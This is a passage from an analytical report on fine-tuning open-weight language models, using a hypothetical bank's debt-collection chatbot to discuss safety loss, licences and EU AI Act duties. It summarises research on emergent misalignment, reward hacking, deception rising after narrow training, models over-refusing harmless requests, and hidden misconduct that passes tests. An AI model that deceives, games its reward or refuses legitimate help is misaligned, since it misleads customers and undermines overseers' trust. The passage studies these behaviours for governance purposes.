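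For the customer who lost her job, the omission almost certainly came from the staff's comparisons and the bank's choice of beta, because the base model's influence favoured her. For a refused loan applicant, the cause could be the base model, the collections data or the interaction between them.

### Safety losses after ordinary tuning

Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, but further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken that behaviour. This general risk has been public since 2023, when Qi and colleagues drew attention to it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They advised customers who customise a model to invest in their own safety mechanisms instead of relying on the original model's.

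*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) gives more recent figures for re-tuned models that anyone can download. It compares eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the chat models they are based on, using 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the average points lost on a 100-point scale.

| Points lost after tuning | Llama versions | Qwen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (declining harmful requests) | 4.9 | −0.7 (a slight gain) |
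| Declining to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 (a gain) | 20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The Llama safety figure does not isolate the effect of ordinary tuning. One of the eight versions is the raw model before Meta's chat training, and leaving it out reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. Both groups also include versions that their makers deliberately made unsafe. The tested models, with one or two billion parameters, are also far smaller than the bank's.

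The differences between individual versions are more informative than the averages. A Qwen version for writing code lost 13.5 points on safety, although coding doesn't require that. Another Qwen version, tuned to operate software tools, gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on harmless requests, so it had mostly become more likely to refuse. If the bank's tuning had that effect, its model would do well on a test of dangerous requests but might still turn away a customer who asked about insolvency.

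Medical fine-tuning also affects safety unevenly. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant safety benefit overall. Safety improved consistently in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, but got worse in three others.

Testing once may not be enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from the National Research Council Canada on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, calls for several rounds of fine-tuning, generation and evaluation before estimating a tuned model's safety, and for tests across the settings available to users. Repeating the process multiplies the cost, so a bank that has tuned a 70-billion-parameter model once may be reluctant to do it five times to check whether the result was luck.

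### Narrow training and wider misconduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. The model then gave violent or domineering answers to some questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not. They called this emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team picked because they gave interesting results, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

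Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models from four families. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly worse in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models, the effect tended to be more severe in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67).

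Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as the bank's model, became significantly worse in one of two runs, although only the random seed differed. An enterprise that tested only the other run would have concluded that its data were harmless.

In most of the affected runs, the misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early avoided it while keeping 93 percent of the task performance on average, and 87 percent in the affected Llama 70B run. For GPT-4o, where customers cannot stop training partway, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Early stopping worked poorly for models trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 of which got worse. But the test questions cover harm and safety, so for these models the test partly measured what the training had taught.

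Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reached a different conclusion about size. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training data. Their measure of change is

shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

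so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. Averaged over everything, Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, at 0.57, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.31. If a model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases before tuning, a shift of 0.31 would bring it to about 45 percent. Size had no clear relation to the result.

The two newest models changed least, with shifts of 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. These results are only weak evidence that newer models are less prone to the problem. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their tuning method reached less of it. They also ran each combination only once, and the split result for Llama 70B suggests that one run is not enough.

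Their work helps explain why studies disagree. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, on average, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, and deception rose in every model. A short list of alarming questions can therefore miss changes that would matter more to a bank's customers than talk of world domination.

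They also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. The danger of narrow training therefore depends on whether it rewards bad answers, and the bank's answers are hard to classify. The pay-now reply is polite and useful to some customers, but it leaves out something that the customer who lost her job needed to know. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4o changed most in deception, which rose by 23 percentage points, and they suggest that writing insecure code without saying so may resemble deceiving someone. If that is right, training a model on replies that leave out needed information could make it less candid elsewhere. None of these experiments used such mild material, so this is only a reason to test the bank's model for candour.

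Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly restores a misaligned model, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and Gong's team controlled for reply length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three common remedies reduced the misconduct but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, a few of them harmless, so a model could pass a standard test and misbehave later.

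Most of these experiments trained models to imitate bad examples, whereas the bank tunes against a reward model. Its situation is closer to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. The invented deadline that the bank's reward model overrates would be an example. Two teams reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct. Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks and found misconduct on other tasks, although Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. MacDiarmid and colleagues found broader misconduct after reward hacking in reinforcement learning of the kind used in production. If this happened at the bank, staff who caught the invented deadlines and deleted them from the logs would have fixed only part of the problem.

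### How far safeguards can survive tuning

An original developer that wants its safeguards to last has to build them in before release. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone develop weapons. They checked every document against a list of technical terms. In one version, they discarded any document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. In another, for part of the data, they used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

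O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models knew little of the targeted biology and did as well as the unfiltered ones on everything else. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out. The researchers report that safeguards added after pretraining have typically struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

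Filtering training data is an advance in limiting weapons knowledge, but it does almost nothing for the bank's customers. It removes knowledge, while they need a model that tends to mention relief when it would help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering can durably limit what a model knows about whole fields of science, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Even for knowledge, the result depends on how the filtering is done, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out material on debt collection would also leave the bank with a model it could hardly use.

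Better pretraining data do not seem to prevent emergent misalignment either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on four mixtures of data. One mixture produced a model that misbehaved noticeably less at the outset, but all four models showed emergent misalignment after narrow tuning.

Other safeguards depend on the enterprise's cooperation. From each original chat model, Han and Takahashi computed a small add-on that can be attached to any re-tuned version without more training. On the Llama versions, it raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost, and recovered about 55 percent of the overall decline. On the Qwen versions, the safety gains came with a larger increase in refusals and a larger drop in general ability. A developer could publish such an add-on with every model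 it releases, but the bank would still have to install it, and an add-on that targets dangerous requests would not restore the missing advice about relief. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, describes technical safeguards for open-weight models in general as immature.

### What each party could have foreseen

Whether a party could have foreseen an effect is partly a legal question, which later sections cover. The experiments bear on the factual question of what each party could have predicted, tested for or prevented with the information it had.

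| Effect | Original developer | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops mentioning relief | Could not have predicted it | Could have seen it in the comparisons and counted it in test replies |
| The reward model inherits leanings from its base | Could measure and publish its model's leanings | Could train reward models from two bases and compare their scores |
| The model declines too little or too much | Could tune trial copies before release and publish the results | Could run the same safety tests before and after tuning |
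| Misconduct spreads to unrelated subjects | Could test how easily its model is affected | Could save checkpoints, repeat the run and test for many kinds of misconduct |
| The model mistreats loan applicants | Could warn against untested uses | Could have collected lending comparisons, tested on lending or not used the model there |

The developer's column covers more general effects than the bank's. By December 2026, any developer of an open-weight model can be expected to know that tuning sometimes damages safety behaviour. It can't know that a bank will ask collections staff to judge replies to people who have lost their jobs, but it could still find out how fragile its model is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow tuning, helped predict how well aligned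 its answers to them would be afterwards. A developer could look for such signs before release, and the bank could do the same before spending money on tuning.

The responsibility of the tuning software's supplier falls in between. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that companies selling fine-tuning as a service give customers access to checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment, because customers without them cannot tell when to stop tuning. A supplier that offers neither has made a foreseeable problem harder to notice. The collections staff could not have predicted any of this, because nobody had told them that their choices might affect how a model treats loan applicants.

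Faults are harder to trace if the bank starts from a version of the model that someone else has already re-tuned. Public libraries hold thousands of these versions, often without a full account of how they were tuned. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models tend to pass through many stages of modification, often in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. If the bank finds a fault in its tuned model, it may be unable to tell whether its own training caused it. Testing the downloaded model before changing it would resolve much of this uncertainty and take far less work than the comparisons.

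Some of the accidents described here would have surprised a careful bank in 2023, and a few might still do so now, such as a fault that appears in one training run but not the next. The bank could have foreseen the problem with loan applicants more easily, because noticing that it had no comparisons about lending required no research on emergent misalignment.

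## What licences and use policies require of the enterprise

The licence is usually the only agreement between the original developer and an enterprise that downloads its model. It lets the enterprise copy, change and use the model under certain conditions, and it disclaims warranty and liability. It may also require the enterprise to pass certain terms on to anyone who receives the model next. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses they forbid. The policy binds the enterprise only if it is part of an agreement the enterprise has accepted.

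### Permissive licences and custom terms

The simplest licence in wide use is MIT. Its standard wording, which Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reproduces, lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep the copyright and permission notices in copies. Apache 2.0 is almost as permissive. It grants perpetual, irrevocable rights to use and modify the work, plus a patent licence that ends if the user sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Anyone who passes on a modified copy has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but an enterprise that keeps its modified copy to itself has none of these duties.

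OpenAI's gpt-oss and most of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, and in 2026 several developers that used to write their own terms moved to permissive licences. Google chose Apache 2.0 for its newest open models and praised the licence's "well-understood terms" in *Gemma 4* (2026). DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports. Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

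Custom terms still govern many older models. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy by reference and requires the user to follow it. Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to versions before Gemma 4, are similar but stricter. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and the user must also delete re-tuned versions on termination.

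Responsible AI licences (RAILs) list forbidden uses in the licence itself, as does DeepSeek's older licence. DeepSeek's restrictions extend to re-tuned versions, and an enterprise must make its own users comply with them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists automated decisions, discrimination and exploitation among the subjects restricted in both DeepSeek's older licence and the RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

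Moonshot AI has moved away from permissive terms. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which required large businesses to display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls K3's licence modified MIT. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps the display rule and adds another for companies that sell access to models. Such a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

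These conditions protect Moonshot's business. Apart from a duty to obey the law, they do not restrict what an enterprise does with the model. The *Kimi Terms of Services* for Moonshot AI's hosted service, however, forbid using output directly to make decisions about a person's credit. The bank could download K3 and use it for such decisions without breaching the K3 licence.

| Terms | Limits on use | Re-tuned copy kept in-house | Disclosure of changes | Audit or termination | Anything on values |
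|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | None | No conditions | Mark changed files when passing on a copy | No audit; only the patent licence can end | Nothing |
| MIT | None | No conditions | None | Neither | Nothing |
| Kimi K3 | Lawful use; separate agreement for large sellers of model access | Purely internal use is exempt from the commercial conditions | None, but large products must display "Kimi K3" | Neither | Nothing |
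| Llama 4 | Use policy | Use policy applies | "Built with Llama" on products; no description of changes | No audit; Meta may terminate for any breach | Bans on harm and deception |
| Gemma before version 4 | Use policy | Use policy applies | Mark changed files when distributing | No audit; Google may restrict use or terminate | Bans on harm and deception |
| Older DeepSeek licence, RAILs | List in the licence | List applies | Mark changed files when distributing | No audit; the developer may restrict use | Bans on discrimination and exploitation |

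The bans in the last column are the closest these texts come to addressing values. None of the texts has a rule on how a re-tuned model should weigh a lender's income against a borrower's hardship, or on whose judgments the enterprise may use to train it.

### Where private use ends

The bank keeps its model in its own data centre, but its customers exchange messages with the model. Each licence's definitions determine whether that counts as private use.

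Moonshot defines internal use as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. The exemption for internal use might cover a loan officer who reads the model's assessment of an application. It does not cover the arrears chat, because customers receive the outputs. The bank would then have to display "Kimi K3" if the service had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It is unclear what counts as revenue for a collections chat. If repayments count, a large lender could easily pass the revenue threshold.

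Google's older Gemma terms define distribution to include making the model's functionality available over the web. On a literal reading, the bank distributes Gemma when it opens the chat to customers, even though no file leaves its servers. It would then have to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with those customers and give them a copy of the terms. A customer behind on her payments would receive a list of prohibited uses but no information about how the bank trained the model.

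The licence shown on a download page may also be incomplete. DeepSeek has released smaller models that it made by training other developers' models to imitate its own. Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to both the MIT licence and the licence of the model DeepSeek started from. If that was a Llama model, Meta's terms still apply. A host can also add terms, as NVIDIA does on its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) page, where it adds its own model agreement to DeepSeek's MIT licence.

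An enterprise can also be bound by the licence of a model it uses only as a judge. Meta used to forbid using Llama to improve other language models. It dropped this ban with version 3.1, according to Mitchell (2024) in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. A bank that had used Llama 3 to score a Qwen model's replies would have breached Meta's terms, even if it never deployed Llama.

### Terms on the most-downloaded models

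Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, in work presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They found that 99.6 percent had a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. They also found that 85.0 percent had an explicit licence, so users of the other 75 models could not point to any clear permission. Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy.

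That last figure would nearly double if it included Qwen, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so the team left Qwen out. The count also predates Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 and Meta's Apache-licensed model, so use policies may well be rarer among new releases than in the sample.

The study's figures for safety information are less reliable, because the team searched the cards for keywords. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities could be among the 256 that the team recorded as covering those dangers.

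### Obstacles to enforcement

Chae and colleagues' main legal argument is that a permissive licence undercuts a separate use policy. Apache 2.0 gives the user broad rights, and its conditions for passing the model on do not include a limit on use. A developer that publishes a use policy elsewhere on its website is trying to take back some of those rights. Qwen is the clearest case. Its usage policy restricts high-risk uses, which might include lending, but a bank that downloaded the model under Apache 2.0 could reply that it already has permission for any use.

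This argument seems right, although some of the evidence for it is weak. Chae and colleagues cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 to show that users need not accept the licence, but that section is about distributors who choose to offer a warranty. Apache 2.0 does not prevent a developer from making a second contract with a user who knowingly agrees to it, but just posting a policy on a web page does not create one.

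US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the foot of the retailer's web pages, because nobody had asked him to agree to them. Meta's position is stronger because its agreement can be accepted by clicking "I Accept". But the agreement also purports to bind anyone who uses the model, and an enterprise that got its copy from someone else may never have clicked anything.

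Copyright would help a developer here because an owner can enforce it against people who never signed a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another federal appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source software licence could be enforced through copyright. But that case concerned code written by people, and US copyright requires a human author. Training produces a model's weights automatically, so Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to qualify. They report no settled precedent, and the rulings they cite concern software and websites.

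If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the bank needs no copyright permission to copy them, and the developer has to rely mainly on contract. The developer would then have to prove that the bank agreed to the terms and broke them. To get damages, it would also have to prove that the breach caused it a loss, and a developer loses little when a bank's model fails to mention relief to a customer.

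All of this assumes the developer finds out. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless the user shares or publishes it. Google's right to restrict Gemma remotely does little against a copy on a bank's own servers. A right to inspect those servers would help, but none of the licences compared here includes one.

Platforms can act when developers do not. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model connected with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Hugging Face's staff cited the licence of an underlying project and judged that the model's political purpose breached a custom term on one of its components. The platform could do this only because the model was publicly available on its site.

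### Whether licences should restrict uses

A restriction can still influence an enterprise that nobody watches. Banks employ lawyers to read licences, and a compliance department that finds a ban on automated decisions may insist that a loan officer review each case. The restriction also gives an employee who objects to a project a rule to cite, and a platform grounds for a takedown. People who intend serious harm are the least likely to care, so use policies probably do most to restrain organisations that are already fairly careful.

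The open-source objection to use restrictions is partly one of principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not approve licences that discriminate against fields of use, so that people can build on a work whether or not its owner approves of their business. Whether a model counts as open source also matters in EU law, which exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

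Custom licences also raise a practical problem, because each needs its own legal reading. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that prohibited uses differ substantially between developers, each of which sets its own. Some restrictions do not protect the public. For example, Meta's use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 deny companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but a company based elsewhere may build a product on the same models and sell it in the EU.

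In cases like the bank's, the objectors have the better case. Use policies restrict models by purpose, and few developers would forbid collecting a lawful debt. The harm comes from how the model goes about it. A developer could require debt-collection models to mention relief, but it would need to know the law in each country, and a legislature or financial regulator is better placed to set such a rule. The case for restrictions is stronger for uses that nearly everyone condemns, especially when the model is public and a platform can remove it.

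Chae and colleagues would keep use policies but give them a firmer legal basis. They rewrite Apache 2.0 for models and attach Meta's Llama 4 policy as an exhibit. The new licence grants rights beyond copyright, which would help if weights turn out not to be copyrightable, and lets the developer terminate it for a material breach. This would remove the contradiction between licence and policy, but it would not give the developer a way to learn of a breach, and the licence would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The team's other suggestions, including download warnings, reports from other users and removal by platforms, also do little once a model is in private use.

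Their proposed safety card is more useful to an enterprise choosing a base model. On it, the developer would name every model that supplied training data or judged answers, and state whether people or AI gave the feedback at each stage. The developer would also report test results, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request presented as role play, and any known threshold at which further training weakens its safeguards. With this card, the bank could learn more about where a base model's leanings may have come from before paying for 100,000 comparisons.

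The card would reveal less about the leanings, because it has no field for what a model favours when interests conflict. Under financial advice, the developer ticks boxes for avoiding specific recommendations and referring people to professionals. A model could do both and still never mention a payment pause. The template also instructs anyone who fine-tunes the model to update or replace the card, but the rewritten licence requires a notice of changes only when someone distributes the new version, so the bank could keep its tuned model in-house without filling in a card.

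### The bank under two licences

Under Apache 2.0, the bank can train its reward model on the collections staff's choices and use the result for both arrears and loans without breaking any condition. It need not notify the developer or tell customers whose model they are talking to. It could probably share the tuned model with a subsidiary on the same terms, because the licence treats companies under common control as one legal entity. If it sold the model to another lender, it would have to mark the changed files. The buyer would learn from this that the weights had changed, but not that collections staff had picked the replies.

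Of the terms in Apache 2.0, the disclaimer bears most directly on who answers for the model. The developer supplies the model "as is", and the bank is solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable and assumes the risks of using it. If the model proves unfit for lending, the bank will find it hard to recover its losses from the developer. The customer who lost her job did not agree to these terms, and liability law determines whether the disclaimer affects her claim.

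Meta's rule on multimodal models would stop the bank from using Llama 4, but it could choose the text-only, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. If the terms match those of Llama 4, the bank would have to display "Built with Llama" prominently in connection with the arrears chat, and Meta does not accept a mention in a footnote. Customers would learn who made the base model, but not that the bank had re-tuned it. Those terms would also require the bank to indemnify Meta, covering the cost if a customer sued Meta over the bank's use of the model. Apache 2.0 requires the bank to indemnify the original developer only if the bank passes the model on and offers its own warranty.

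The use policy might also apply to what the model tells customers. Meta explains that "disinformation" in the policy covers information presented in a way that leads to a false conclusion, if it is intended to mislead or does mislead. An invented deadline fits that description. The pay-now reply is a less clear case, because every sentence in it may be true. But if the customer who lost her job concludes that paying by Friday is her only option, the reply has misled her, even if no one at the bank meant it to. The bank would answer that a ban on disinformation is meant for propaganda and hoaxes, and a court might well agree.

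If Meta did learn of the reply and established a breach, it could terminate the licence and require the bank to delete Llama. The bank would lose the model and the money it had spent on tuning, but it would still have the 100,000 comparisons and could use them to train the same preference into a model with an Apache 2.0 licence.

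## How the EU AI Act divides duties between developer and modifier

The bank's licence lets it change the model's values almost at will, but the EU's AI Act can impose duties on it whatever the licence allows. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one the bank downloaded, can perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system, such as the bank's arrears chat, is what people use, and it usually combines a model with an interface and other software. A company can therefore be responsible for a system without being responsible for the model inside it. For both models and systems, the provider has the heaviest duties, so the bank's duties depend largely on whether re-tuning makes it a provider.

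### When re-tuning creates a new model provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, addressed the question in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

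Sources differ on how firm the one-third figure is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the test. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the test and one-third as a rule of thumb. CMS's reading is closer to the guidelines, which call for a case-by-case assessment. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

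For some large language models, the guidelines accept a simple estimate of training compute. These models are dense, which means that they use all their parameters on every token, and have the transformer architecture, the usual design for language models. The estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the bank's 70-billion-parameter model is of this kind and the original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The training would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

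The bank's 100,000 comparisons contain 200,000 replies. If each reply and the customer's message together have 1,000 tokens, training a reward model the same size as the bank's model on them once would take 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Tuning the bank's model on two million sampled replies of the same length would take another 8.4 × 10²⁰. The total would be about 9 × 10²⁰, less than 1/2,000 of the threshold.

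Other reasonable assumptions would not change the outcome. The parameter count is the same for the original training and the tuning, so it cancels out, and the bank would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion. The 200 billion tokens in Thomson Reuters's project would be 4 percent of that.

The bank may not have to count the computing used for the reward model, which turns the staff's judgments into a target for training. Under the guidelines, a company working on an ordinary general-purpose model counts only computing that directly updates the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it must count more but can still leave out reward models.

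A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead.

| Situation | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of the bank's total |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute known or estimated | 2.1 × 10²⁴ (a third of the original) | About 2,300 |
| Unknown; ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) | About 36 |
| Unknown; model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (a third of 10²⁵) | About 3,600 |

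The bank's compute is below all three thresholds, but a larger project could exceed the fallback threshold for ordinary models. Training the bank's model on 200 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, which is above the fallback but far less than a third of the original compute. An enterprise planning such a project has good reason to choose a developer that publishes its token count, because it can then estimate the original compute and use the one-third threshold instead of the fallback.

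If the bank did become the model's provider, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document the change and the new data sources, apply a copyright policy to the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. The summary would probably have to mention the comparisons, so the public might learn that collections staff had helped shape the model. If the base model had systemic risk, the bank would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

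A company can also become a model's provider without tuning it. Some developers exclude the EU when they release a model elsewhere. If the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, and a company still builds the model into a system for use in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A bank that ignored such an exclusion could therefore be responsible for the whole model.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking. It can revise or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, but it does not appear to have done so by December 2026. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still has the July 2025 text.

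### Whether compute can stand in for values

The European Commission uses compute as the measure because many companies have to work out whether they are providers, and compute is fairly easy to estimate. It also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. A relative threshold treats small and large models alike, because a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to use enough data to make the copyright and summary duties worthwhile. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

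The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and does not offer it as a measure of values. The earlier calculations for the bank show that it would be a poor one. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 makes the relief-rights reply almost disappear, but a training run of the same length uses the same compute at either setting. The compute would also stay the same if the bank reversed every comparison so that relief always won. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only 5,400 examples of insecure code caused wider misconduct in some large models.

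In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) doubt that compute is a good measure even of behaviour in general. They list it among several possible proxies, along with cost and the amount and variety of data, and conclude that only experiments can establish how well any of these predicts a change in behaviour. Prediction is difficult partly because some fine-tuning methods need far fewer resources than others, and because adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

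Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather test the two models directly. Their preferred measure scores each model on a few broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

distance = sum over capabilities of |original score − modified score|

This would also miss the change at the bank. The re-tuned model no longer mentions payment pauses, but it may know as much about them as the original did, in which case the distance is zero. The study acknowledges that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but it leaves measuring propensities to future work. It also describes a method that compares the two models' answers question by question and can focus on one subject. With questions about arrears, that method could detect the bank's change. The team considers it less suitable for general-purpose models, because covering everything they can do would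 take a huge number of tests.

Compute is still a defensible basis for the duties that depend on it, which mostly concern documentation and copyright. A test based on values would need an agreed way to measure them, and every company that made a chatbot more polite might count as a model provider. The Commission could reasonably leave harmful changes in values to the rules on AI systems, which depend on what a system is used for. But the strictest of those rules cover only certain uses, and debt collection is not clearly one of them.

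### What the original developer owes after an open release

While the bank stays below the threshold, the original developer remains the model's provider. Article 53 normally requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build the model into AI systems. It also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Unless the model has systemic risk, releasing it under a free and open-source licence removes the two documentation duties and excuses a developer outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that an open release already provides transparency. The copyright and summary duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data.

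According to the European Commission's guidelines, an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it free of charge. The weights, the architecture and information on usage must also be public. Apache 2.0 and MIT clearly meet the licensing conditions. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because it requires large sellers of model access to sign a separate agreement. Llama 4's probably does not either, because it excludes companies based in the EU. A licence may ban dangerous uses if the bans are proportionate and based on objective criteria, so a developer with an acceptable use policy can still qualify.

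The bank may therefore be entitled to less information about a model with a more permissive licence. For an Apache-licensed model, it can expect the training summary and public information on capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. A developer that uses a more restrictive licence must also give companies like the bank details such as where its training data came from and how it curated them. Even then, the developer need not describe what the model favours when considerations conflict. The European Commission's FAQ lists intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications and training data, but no such description.

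The exemption also depends on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The bank's base model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, is below that threshold, but a model of the same size trained on 24 trillion tokens would exceed it. Its developer would then have to provide full documentation even under Apache 2.0, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model did not present systemic risk.

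These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. If the bank chose Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, it might therefore have to wait for a training summary. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply to model providers, so they do not cover the bank's tuning as long as it stays below the threshold.

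### Keeping the model in-house

The bank's weights never leave its own data centre, but that alone does not exempt it from the Act's rules on models. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an exception for a provider's own model used in purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The model must also not have systemic risk.

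Neither of the bank's uses meets these conditions. The arrears chat is part of a service to customers, and a loan assessment affects the applicant's rights. The European Commission would therefore treat the model as placed on the market, even though nobody else has a copy. The bank avoids a model provider's duties because it used little computing power, not because it kept the model private.

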